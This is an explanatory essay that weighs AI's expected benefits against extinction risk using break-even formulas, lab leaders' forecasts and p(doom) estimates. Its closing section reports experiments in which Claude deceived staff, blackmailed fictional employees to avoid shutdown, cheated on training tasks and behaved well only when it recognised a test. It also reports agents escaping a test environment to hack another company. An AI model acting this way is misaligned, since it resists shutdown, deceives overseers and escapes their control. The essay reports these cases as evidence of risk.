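# Do AI's benefits justify accepting a risk of human extinction?

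## What is the argument that AI's benefits justify a risk of extinction?

Some people who run or work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, believe that the technology could kill everyone, yet they keep building it. They also believe that it could cure most diseases, make goods abundant and speed up science. Philosophers, economists and the companies' own staff disagree about whether these possible benefits could justify the danger. One way to reconcile the two beliefs is to weigh the expected benefits against the expected loss in a short calculation.

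Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023, which places the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Two years later, Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI and a 75 per cent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

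In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He said he focuses on the risks because they are all that stands between humanity and "a fundamentally positive future". His hopes for that future cover physical and mental health, poverty, peace and work.

### The basic terms

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an operation has a 90 per cent chance of adding ten years to a patient's life, and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient, who would otherwise have lived five more years. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5 years. No single patient gains 8.5 years, which is an average over the many such operations a surgeon performs. There is only one human population, so the outcomes of the AI gamble could not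 be averaged in this way.

Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Published estimates often combine it with the risk of permanent loss of human control, in which people may survive but no longer decide what happens to them. An estimate that covers both will be higher than one for extinction alone.

The informal term p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but its exact meaning varies by speaker. Axios defined it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei gave a probability that things go very badly, which could include other outcomes. Hubinger gave the probability of a particular outcome by a particular deadline, so the two people can't be ranked by their numbers.

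Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work. Amodei prefers to discuss "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run in millions of copies. A system could meet this definition without being superintelligent. If such a system could deliver most of the cures, the case for going on to build superintelligence would be weaker.

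### The argument in premises

With the terms in place, the reasoning looks like this:

1. If people build superintelligence and it goes well, humanity gains a benefit of size B.
2. If they build it and it goes badly, everyone dies, and humanity suffers a loss of size L.
3. The probability that it goes badly is p.
4. The alternative to building it is a world that carries on without these benefits.
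5. One should choose the option with the higher expected value.

People should therefore build superintelligence if the chance of success times B is greater than the chance of failure times L.

This argument is a reconstruction, and a lab leader need not accept all of it. Altman said in October 2026 that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this ..." (quoted in Tangermann 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). That is the same kind of trade, but for smaller harms. He excluded catastrophic risks and loss of control (Sunil 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*).

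### The break-even risk

The premises lead to a formula for the highest probability of extinction at which building still comes out ahead. Count the world without superintelligence as zero, so that B and L both measure distance from it. Building then has an expected value of:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Building beats not building when this sum is above zero, which means when (1 − p) × B > p × L. Multiply out the left side and move the terms in p together, and the condition becomes B > p × (B + L). Divide both sides by B + L, and the break-even risk is:

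p* = B / (B + L)

If the benefit equals the loss, then p* = 1/2, and building has the higher expected value at any risk below 50 per cent. If the benefit is a quarter as large as the loss, then p* = 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 per cent.

Only the ratio of B to L matters, so the unit can be years of life, money or anything else, provided that both sides use the same one. The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who names a risk and defends building on these grounds has committed to a minimum size for the benefit, which is p / (1 − p) times the loss:

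| Risk of extinction | Smallest benefit that would justify it |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 of the loss |
| 10% | 1/9 of the loss |
| 20% | 1/4 of the loss |
| 25% | 1/3 of the loss |
| 50% | equal to the loss |
| 90% | 9 times the loss |

Amodei did not say that his 25 per cent was a pure extinction risk, but if it were, this kind of defence would require benefits worth at least a third of everything humanity stands to lose. That is a large claim, though someone who expects AI to end most disease and ageing might well make it.

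Some people state their threshold directly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction probability a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and sets his own at 2 per cent. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who discusses the idea in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), declines to give his own number but places it far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double digits. A Faust parameter need not come from the formula, since a person may turn down a gamble for reasons unrelated to its expected value.

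### Where people dispute the premises

The algebra is sound, so any disagreement has to be about what goes into it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and measures both the benefits and the losses in years of life for people now living. On his main assumptions, the break-even risk is about 97 per cent. It falls to about 33 per cent if success adds only 20 years (B) to the 40 that an average person has left (L), because B is then half of L. The result therefore depends heavily on a single medical forecast.

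The acceptable risk of extinction also shrinks as the value of the future grows. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies a break-even test to scientific research in general. For a given extinction risk, it calculates how valuable the future must be before a year of science does more harm than good. Forecasts from superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, imply a risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year, which puts the threshold at roughly 19,000 to 90,000 years of life at today's population and living standards. Estimates from specialists in the relevant fields imply a risk about 150 times higher, which lowers the threshold to between 100 and 500 years, so people who agree about the benefits of science could still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the risk.

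Even a small risk can be worth a large sacrifice to avoid. In the model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid risks of about 1 per cent. This measures the value of removing the danger from AI, but does not settle whether AI with the danger is better than no AI. A planner could consistently want to build the technology and to spend heavily on making it safer.

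B and L also depend on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people, here those already alive. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who might exist in the future also counts. In Häggström's example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now living amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Including the 10,000 trillion people who might one day live on Earth, by one of Bostrom's estimates, raises that figure to 10 billion.

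Some would go further and count the welfare of AI systems too. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. On this view, human extinction would not destroy everything of value, so L is smaller and the acceptable risk is higher. This calculation uses the same formula, but with inputs that most humans would reject.

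Nobody has measured p. There is no widely accepted estimate of when an AI catastrophe might happen and no consensus on how likely one is, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The argument also treats building superintelligence as one decision, while companies decide separately about each new model, so a risk threshold for the whole enterprise cannot also serve as the threshold for each model. Häggström points out that a 2 per cent risk, if acceptable for one release, would presumably be acceptable for the next release and for every competitor's. If the risks are independent, 35 such releases give a better than even chance of extinction.

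People also question the rule of choosing the higher expected value. The 50 per cent case above is like a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. Under the formula, this is an even bet, and one extra year for heads makes it favourable. Bostrom observes that few people would accept the flip, and that they may still refuse it with the extra year. One explanation is that people value later years less than the years they already expect to have. If so, the rule still holds, but counting years overstates B. Another explanation is that people reasonably want protection against the worst outcome, whatever the average, which would mean the rule itself needs to change.

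Another doubt about the rule concerns very small probabilities. Häggström is reluctant to condemn a one-in-a-million risk on expected value alone, because decision theorists have never agreed on how to handle a minute probability multiplied by an enormous loss. This doubt gives little reason to set the rule aside if the estimated risk is 10 or 25 per cent, since patients and insurers deal with probabilities of that size all the time.

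Even if AI's expected benefits outweighed the risk, that would not settle who may decide to take it. The premises refer to what "one" should choose, as if humanity were a single person weighing a personal risk. In practice, a few companies make a choice whose consequences everyone bears. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, but who at least asks the passengers first. He notes that Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives may be at stake. The Current Affairs article *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to private companies having such power over the human future at all.

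Finally, the break-even risk can show only whether building AI now is better than never building it, and building it later may also be an option. Suppose that B and L are both 100 and the risk today is 20 per cent, well below the break-even level of 50 per cent. Building now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60. Now suppose that a delay would halve the risk to 10 per cent but lose a tenth of the benefit, because some people would die waiting. Building later then has an expected value of 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 100, or 71, so waiting is better even though building now passes the break-even test. If the delay reduced the risk only to 19 per cent, the expected value of waiting would fall to about 54, and building now would be better.

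Waiting does do harm, since some people die before treatments improve. Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 per cent to roughly 95 per cent within three or four years, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Amodei traces his sense of urgency to that death. Even so, both he and Altman called for slower development in September 2026. Altman wrote in a post quoted by ABC11 that pacing did not mean stopping, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The people closest to the technology evidently think governments and companies could change its speed together, even if no single lab can risk slowing down alone.

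Some people building AI add that rivals will build it anyway, as Amodei does in *The Adolescence of Technology*, or that one person's refusal would change nothing. Those claims are about what abstaining would achieve. They don't affect whether the benefits outweigh the risk, because a gamble that is bad for humanity is just as bad if someone else would have taken it.

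## What benefits do lab leaders expect, and do those benefits require superintelligence?

The break-even risk depends on B, the benefit if the technology goes well. Amodei described that benefit in detail in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote about powerful AI rather than superintelligence, and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would have expert knowledge and run in millions of copies. It could use a computer as a remote worker does, direct laboratory robots and human assistants, and work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

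Amodei does not expect these systems to transform the world in days. He borrows from economics the idea of a marginal return, which is the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. In the same way, he asks how much faster a task would go if whoever did it were smarter, and what would hold it back once intelligence was plentiful. He names five limits:

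- Experiments take time. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even a vastly better computer can see only slightly further ahead.
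- People impose constraints, through laws on clinical trials, for example, or through their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, hold however intelligent a system is.

He thinks a capable AI could get around some of these limits over time, perhaps by inventing a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment, but it could never get around physical laws.

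### Why Amodei expects a century of biology in a decade

Amodei bases his forecast for biology on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He believes that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because the same few people often make several of them and because some came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

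Many of these discoveries are also independent of one another, so copies of an AI could pursue them at the same time. At ten times the current speed, the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could happen in one year, because experiments and equipment need several rounds of trial and error.

This argument's weakness is that its examples are all successes. Many equally clever ideas may have failed in the laboratory, and anyone who looks only at the ones that worked tends to overrate talent and underrate luck.

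When a project's steps must be done in sequence, the steps that can't be shortened also limit how much faster it can go. If they take up a fraction s of the project's time, it can become at most 1/s times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. If those steps are experiments that take up 30 per cent of the time, the limit is about 3.3 times, and a tenfold gain is possible only if s is no more than 10 per cent. Amodei's answer is to run many projects at once, which could multiply the number of discoveries each year even if each one took almost as long as it does now. That would need far more laboratory space and equipment, unless AI became much better at choosing which experiments to run.

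### The benefits he lists

Amodei calls his predictions guesses and says he used no rigorous method to draw up the list for biology. Most of his predictions concern the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

| Area | What Amodei thinks is possible | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant strains may persist, and worldwide eradication depends on reducing poverty |
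| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most existing cases | Conditions that affect much of the body may take longest |
| Alzheimer's disease | Simple treatments eventually prevent it | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Lifespan | It doubles, to about 150 years | Researchers might not know within the period that they had succeeded |
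| Mental illness | Doctors can cure or prevent most of it | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain may be harder |
| Poverty | Developing economies grow by 20% a year | He calls this a "dream scenario", not the default |
| Governance | Courts become fairer, public services better and democracies stronger | He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself |

Some of these claims go beyond speeding up existing trends. Amodei says cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for several decades. At that pace, a 95 per cent fall would take about 148 years, longer than the century of ordinary progress he uses as his measure. He expects better drugs to break the trend, and they might, but that is an additional assumption.

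His forecast that lifespans will double makes a similar jump. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75 years, but he acknowledges that most of that gain came from saving children. Doubling it again would require doctors to slow ageing itself. Bostrom's break-even risk is very sensitive to this forecast.

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because greater intelligence does not easily solve corruption and weak institutions. Income per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. Ignoring population growth, economic growth of 20 per cent a year would raise it to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so the region would take about ten years to approach China's present level. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

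He is least confident about governance. AI could help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance, so he wants a coalition of democracies to gain and keep the lead in AI. A benefit that depends on their success should count towards B only in proportion to the chance that they succeed.

Altman's blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) focuses more on abundance than on medicine, and mentions cures only in passing. He expects intelligence and energy to become plentiful in the 2030s, and the cost of AI to fall close to the cost of electricity. The world would then grow rich fast enough to consider social policies that were never realistic before. Unlike Amodei, he explicitly links these gains to superintelligence, but he suggests that developers first solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term. The benefits he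 describes therefore assume that AI goes well. He also predicted that systems able to reach new insights would arrive in 2026, which happened in mathematics.

### What the results of 2025 and 2026 support

The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast of cures begin only once powerful AI exists. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he still expected it within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It is therefore too early to judge the forecast, though recent results test some of the steps towards cures.

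The strongest evidence for his view comes from mathematics. He lists proving unsolved theorems among the things powerful AI could do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, though a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method.

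Many copies of a capable system can evidently solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Whether they could do the same in medicine is less clear, because a computer can check a proof on its own, but testing a treatment involves growing cells or recruiting patients.

AI-designed proteins still have to be tested in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News, so a laboratory would need to test about nine to find one that binds. That is a useful success rate, but binding is an early step in developing a drug. A drug also has to reach the right tissue, change the course of the disease and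 avoid serious side effects, and researchers learn most of this from tests in animals and people.

The best evidence from patients concerns a much narrower use of AI. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening, covering about 106,000 women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. Finding more cancers at screening should help patients, but these results do not show how many deaths the system would prevent.

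Amodei argues that trials take so long because most new drugs barely work and researchers need huge studies to detect their effects. He is right that weaker effects require larger trials. The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a treatment with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks even that was too slow.

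But a strong effect does not shorten every trial. Researchers testing a vaccine can count infections within months, while those testing a drug against ageing might need decades to show that it works. After approval, someone still has to manufacture a treatment, pay for it and persuade people to take it. We can learn almost nothing about those steps from results in mathematics and protein design.

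Studies of working scientists also show that AI helps more with thinking and writing than with laboratory work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed more than 600 scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. As computation became easier, the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and checking results.

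Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. Data gathering takes up about 29 per cent of research time but only about 12 per cent of those sessions, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. If data gathering could not go any faster, the 1/s limit would cap the overall speedup of research at about 3.5 times. Some data gathering is already digital, so the real cap would be higher.

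The same researchers modelled how much AI might speed up science. In their scenarios, which they don't offer as forecasts, current AI about doubles output in statistics and computer science, and AI that automated every non-physical step would multiply it by up to 15 or 16. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Most of the cures Amodei expects depend on those two fields.

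*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who sign up for such a plan are likely to be keener on AI than their colleagues. The three companies behind these studies were also studying their own products.

Progress depends on the importance of results as well as their number. The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, to build a tool for exact calculations, and found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) explains in *Claude-shaped science* that the connections to these fields were at first often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so he worked with specialists to find questions that mattered to them.

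### Who expects a Nobel-level discovery?

People's estimates of B vary with how capable they expect AI to become. In *The AI expectations gap*, a study published by Anthropic (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91 per cent of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults.

The surveys in August covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). When pollsters asked a new sample of adults the question in September, the figure rose to 44 per cent. The employees and the adults held similar views of what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how quickly it would improve. The researchers also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied US economic growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median employee's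 implied 17.1 per cent.

Employees see frontier systems every day, which may make them better informed. They also chose to work for a company that profits if the optimists are right. Either fact could explain part of the gap. The question was about technical ability, so a person could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still think a cure for most cancers was decades away.

### Which benefits belong in B?

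Even if all of Amodei's forecasts are correct, B should include only the benefits that people would lose or receive later without the dangerous system. They might obtain some of the cures without it, so it would be a mistake to count every cure as a reason for taking the risk.

Amodei predicts that AI will quickly deliver what human biologists would have achieved anyway in 50 to 100 years. The benefit is mostly that those discoveries come sooner. That matters enormously to people who would die while waiting, but much less to people born in 2150, who would have the cures either way.

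The break-even formula can take this into account. Let A be the expected value of the best alternative to the dangerous system, measured from the same zero as B and L. That alternative might be ordinary science, or science with safer AI. Building the dangerous system has the higher expected value only if:

(1 − p) × B − p × L > A

Rearranging gives a new break-even risk:

p* = (B − A) / (B + L)

When A is zero, this is the formula from before. As A grows, the acceptable risk shrinks, because people who already have a good alternative gain less from the gamble and have more to lose. If B and L are both 100, the results are:

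| Value of the alternative (A) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 25% |
| 80 | 10% |
| 90 | 5% |

A safer route could still carry some risk of extinction. If that risk were 2 per cent and the route otherwise delivered benefits of 80, its expected value would be 0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × 100, or 76.4. The break-even risk for the more dangerous system would then rise from 10 to 11.8 per cent. Deaths during any delay would also reduce the safer route's expected value.

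No one has measured A. On these figures, anyone who thinks AI's benefits justify a 20 per cent risk has to believe that the best alternative is worth less than 60 per cent as much as success with the dangerous system. Describing how wonderful success would be, as Amodei and Altman do, can't establish that.

### Could narrower AI deliver the cures?

Some researchers think A is large. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a "Scientist AI" is proposed by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and his colleagues. An agent chooses actions to achieve goals, but their system would only try to explain what it observes. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain the answers were. A biologist could ask how likely a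 molecule was to block a certain protein, and then decide whether to test it.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including medical progress, without combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine all three, and recommends building tools that do not. AlphaFold, for example, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at its task but is neither general nor autonomous.

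There is evidence that AI can deliver benefits without superintelligence. AlphaFold's creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The Swedish screening trial shows that AI can help patients without running a research programme by itself. Codreanu and colleagues catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and the scientists they surveyed used such models about as much as they used AI coding assistants.

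Amodei anticipates part of this argument and rejects it. He envisions AI as a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, designs experiments, and directs the robots or people who carry them out, and he says people misunderstand him when they picture a tool for analysing data. A tool that speeds up only one stage of research soon reaches the 1/s limit, so he wants AI to speed up every stage. *Machines of Loving Grace* also mentions that general systems could design better specialised tools, so a world without general AI might have fewer tools like AlphaFold.

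*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, supports the same side of the argument. It forecasts that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months, and could greatly extend healthy life. That pace is faster than Amodei thinks likely. The paper also warns that AI might take over.

The evidence on how scientists use AI does not settle whether these benefits require superintelligence. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists mostly use general language models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations within a field. OpenAI's protein designs also came from general models with specialised help. Using narrow tools alone would probably be slower than combining them with general models. But human scientists were using the general models in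 those studies, so the models' usefulness does not show that medicine needs systems that can run whole research programmes without people.

A Scientist AI would have broad knowledge, so it might avoid some of the weaknesses of narrow tools. It could suggest experiments across many fields while people decided which to run. This would be slower than using autonomous systems, because people would have to read the suggestions, make decisions and organise the work. The slowdown would be modest if most of the delay in medicine comes from waiting for cells, animals and patients, but autonomous systems would save much more time if most of it comes from a shortage of skilled researchers. It may also be hard to keep the system non-agentic, since a user could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and connect the answers to a program that acts on them.

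Amodei's reasoning about limits is an argument against going further than powerful AI. He expects AI to help build more capable AI, but thinks this will affect science less than people imagine, because experiments and institutions will limit progress. On his account, the cures require powerful AI but not superintelligence. Stopping at powerful AI might avoid some of the danger, but not all of it, since powerful AI as he defines it already has the intelligence, generality and autonomy that worry Aguirre.

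Ageing is the hardest case for narrower AI because it involves many processes throughout the body, and treating one may do little about the rest or make them worse. A system that understood all of biology might find combinations of treatments that specialised tools would miss.

Yet Amodei guesses that the most important requirement is a reliable biomarker, a measurement that would show early whether a drug was slowing ageing. Finding one is largely a problem of prediction from medical data, which specialised models can do. Researchers would then have to follow people for years to confirm that the biomarker predicted longer lives. A superintelligence would face much the same wait unless it could simulate the human body well enough to replace the study.

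## What odds of catastrophe do lab leaders give, and do they say the benefits outweigh them?

Lab leaders who predict enormous benefits from AI have also given odds that it ends in disaster. Someone who hears both predictions may assume that the leaders think the benefits are worth the danger. But a statement that mentions both could mean any of these things:

- The benefits justify the risk, so building AI is worthwhile at the present odds.
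- The benefits are a reason to reduce the risk, because people who stand to gain more from AI also lose more if it goes wrong.
- The risk is acceptable only below some level, and above it developers should stop.

A lab leader who says AI's potential benefits are a reason to reduce its risks hasn't said whether those benefits would justify accepting the risks if they weren't reduced.

### The estimates

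*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives two of the best-known p(doom) estimates: 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei and 10 to 20 per cent for Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI. The article does not date either figure or define doom. Amodei reportedly gave his range in 2023, and Musk gave his in 2024.

The table also includes Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; and Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies.

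| Date | Speaker | Estimate | Event | Benefit named | Does the speaker say the benefit outweighs the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportedly 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% | "Doom", with no definition or deadline | None reported | Not reported |
| Reportedly 2024 | Musk | 10–20% | "Doom", with no definition or deadline | A good scenario, with no details | Reportedly yes |
| 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | A 75% chance that they go "really, really well" | Not reported |
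| January 2026 | Amodei | "Our odds are good" | Humanity overcomes the risks of powerful AI | A "hugely better world" | No, he argues for reducing the risk |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | None reported | Not reported |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Calls the risks "serious" | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years | No, he calls for a slower pace |
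| September 2026 | Altman | Calls a 10% risk unacceptable | AI kills everyone by the end of the decade | Cures for all diseases | No |
| September 2026 | Hassabis | None reported | None reported | None reported | Not reported, but he supports a slower pace |
| September 2026 | Huang | "Zero chance" | The world ends in 2030 | None reported | Not reported |
| October 2026 | Altman | None reported | Hacks, scams and other misuse | Far more good uses than bad ones | Yes for these harms, no for catastrophe |
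| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | None reported | Humans surrender control to AI | None reported | No, they would give up superintelligence first |

The events differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Amodei's 25 per cent is at the top of his earlier range, but he may have been thinking of different outcomes, so the figure does not show that he had become more pessimistic.

Huang's claim that AI will not end the world in 2030 is consistent with Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that it will do so by 2036. But Huang clearly meant to dismiss the broader fear as well. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Promises Not to Kill Everybody Before 2030* that Huang told CBS News that scaring people was unnecessary and irresponsible, and adds that Huang has a huge financial interest in AI. If the risk were zero, there would be no need to weigh the benefits against it.

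Reporters also disagree about who gave the estimate of more than 10 per cent. Tangermann credits Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware credits Hubinger, who still works there and who added that the company was "trying its best". In a later article, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, Shontell (2026) attributes the estimate to Anthropic's head of alignment, which also points to a current employee. Hubinger's reassurance is about the company's effort, which doesn't by itself make the risk worth taking.

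### Who says the benefits justify the risk?

In 2024, Musk reportedly put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent and added that the good scenario outweighs the bad one. If he meant that the benefits make up for a risk of extinction, then by the break-even formula he must value them at no less than a ninth of the loss at 10 per cent, or a quarter at 20 per cent. But he may have meant only that the good scenario is more likely, which already follows from his odds and does not settle whether the gamble is worth taking.

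In 2025 he reportedly said that he would like to be alive to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly. That preference about his own life gives other people no reason to accept the risk.

Altman's position is less clear because he has said different things about different harms. PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'* reports that in an early interview he called the best case "so unbelievably good" that he struggled to imagine it, and warned that misuse of AI could mean "lights out for all". He did not weigh these extremes against each other.

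In an October 2026 interview with Politico, Sam Altman was asked how his view of AI rules differed from Anthropic's. He said the world should accept "some bad things" for the sake of the benefits and of people's agency. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, also quotes him as saying that people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand, "but don't accept, like, the really catastrophic risk". Sunil reported that he counted a serious loss of control to AI among the risks to reject.

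Altman therefore says that the benefits justify the risk, but only for harms that society can recover from. Quoting "some bad things" without the rest would make him seem to defend accepting a risk of extinction, when he was defending open access.

Sam Altman told Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI rather than let a single lab control it and distribute the benefits to everyone else. He said some people want that arrangement because they fear the danger, and called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would cover only the most advanced models. In August, Altman had told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about AI escaping human control, but also that fear of this could lead to most people losing their say over the future, SiliconANGLE reported.

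In his remarks to Shontell, he refused to accept a 10 per cent risk of AI killing everyone. Fortune saw a change of tone between the Politico interview and these remarks, but the two are compatible, since a person can tolerate scams and still refuse to risk extinction.

The two kinds of harm are hard to tell apart beforehand. Earlier in 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. This was a hack, which Altman says the world should be prepared to accept, but it also involved AI acting outside its developer's control, which he says the world should not accept. Altman told Shontell that the incident had surprised him, though he would not describe it and the related incidents as a total loss of control. A rule that accepts only bounded and well-understood risks offers little protection against a risk that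 developers wrongly believe they understand.

### Amodei on reducing the risk

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 as a companion to his earlier essay about AI's benefits. He imagines 50 million geniuses appearing in one country in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser would worry about. The geniuses might have hostile aims. Terrorists might use them to build weapons, or a dictator to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put many people out of work or change the world faster than it could adjust.

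He rejects two opposite views of the first danger, that AI systems might turn against people. One is that this cannot happen because developers train the systems to follow instructions. Experiments have already shown otherwise:

- Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and worked against their instructions.
- When researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other major developers often did the same.
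- Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where it could. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei's explanation is that the model had come to treat itself as a "bad person". The problem went away when researchers told it that cheating on those tasks was welcome.

Amodei rejects the opposite view, that disaster is inevitable. Its proponents argue that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many goals will learn to seek power and eventually take it from humans. He thinks they mistake a neat story for proof. They assume that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He concludes that misalignment, in which an AI system's aims conflict with what people want, is neither inevitable nor even probable "from first principles",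 but is still "a real risk with a measurable probability".

Testing does not remove that risk, because a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests. When researchers altered another model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real use, it behaved worse. Amodei therefore wants several safeguards: training that gives models good values, tools for examining what happens inside them, monitoring of models in use, and laws that bind every company.

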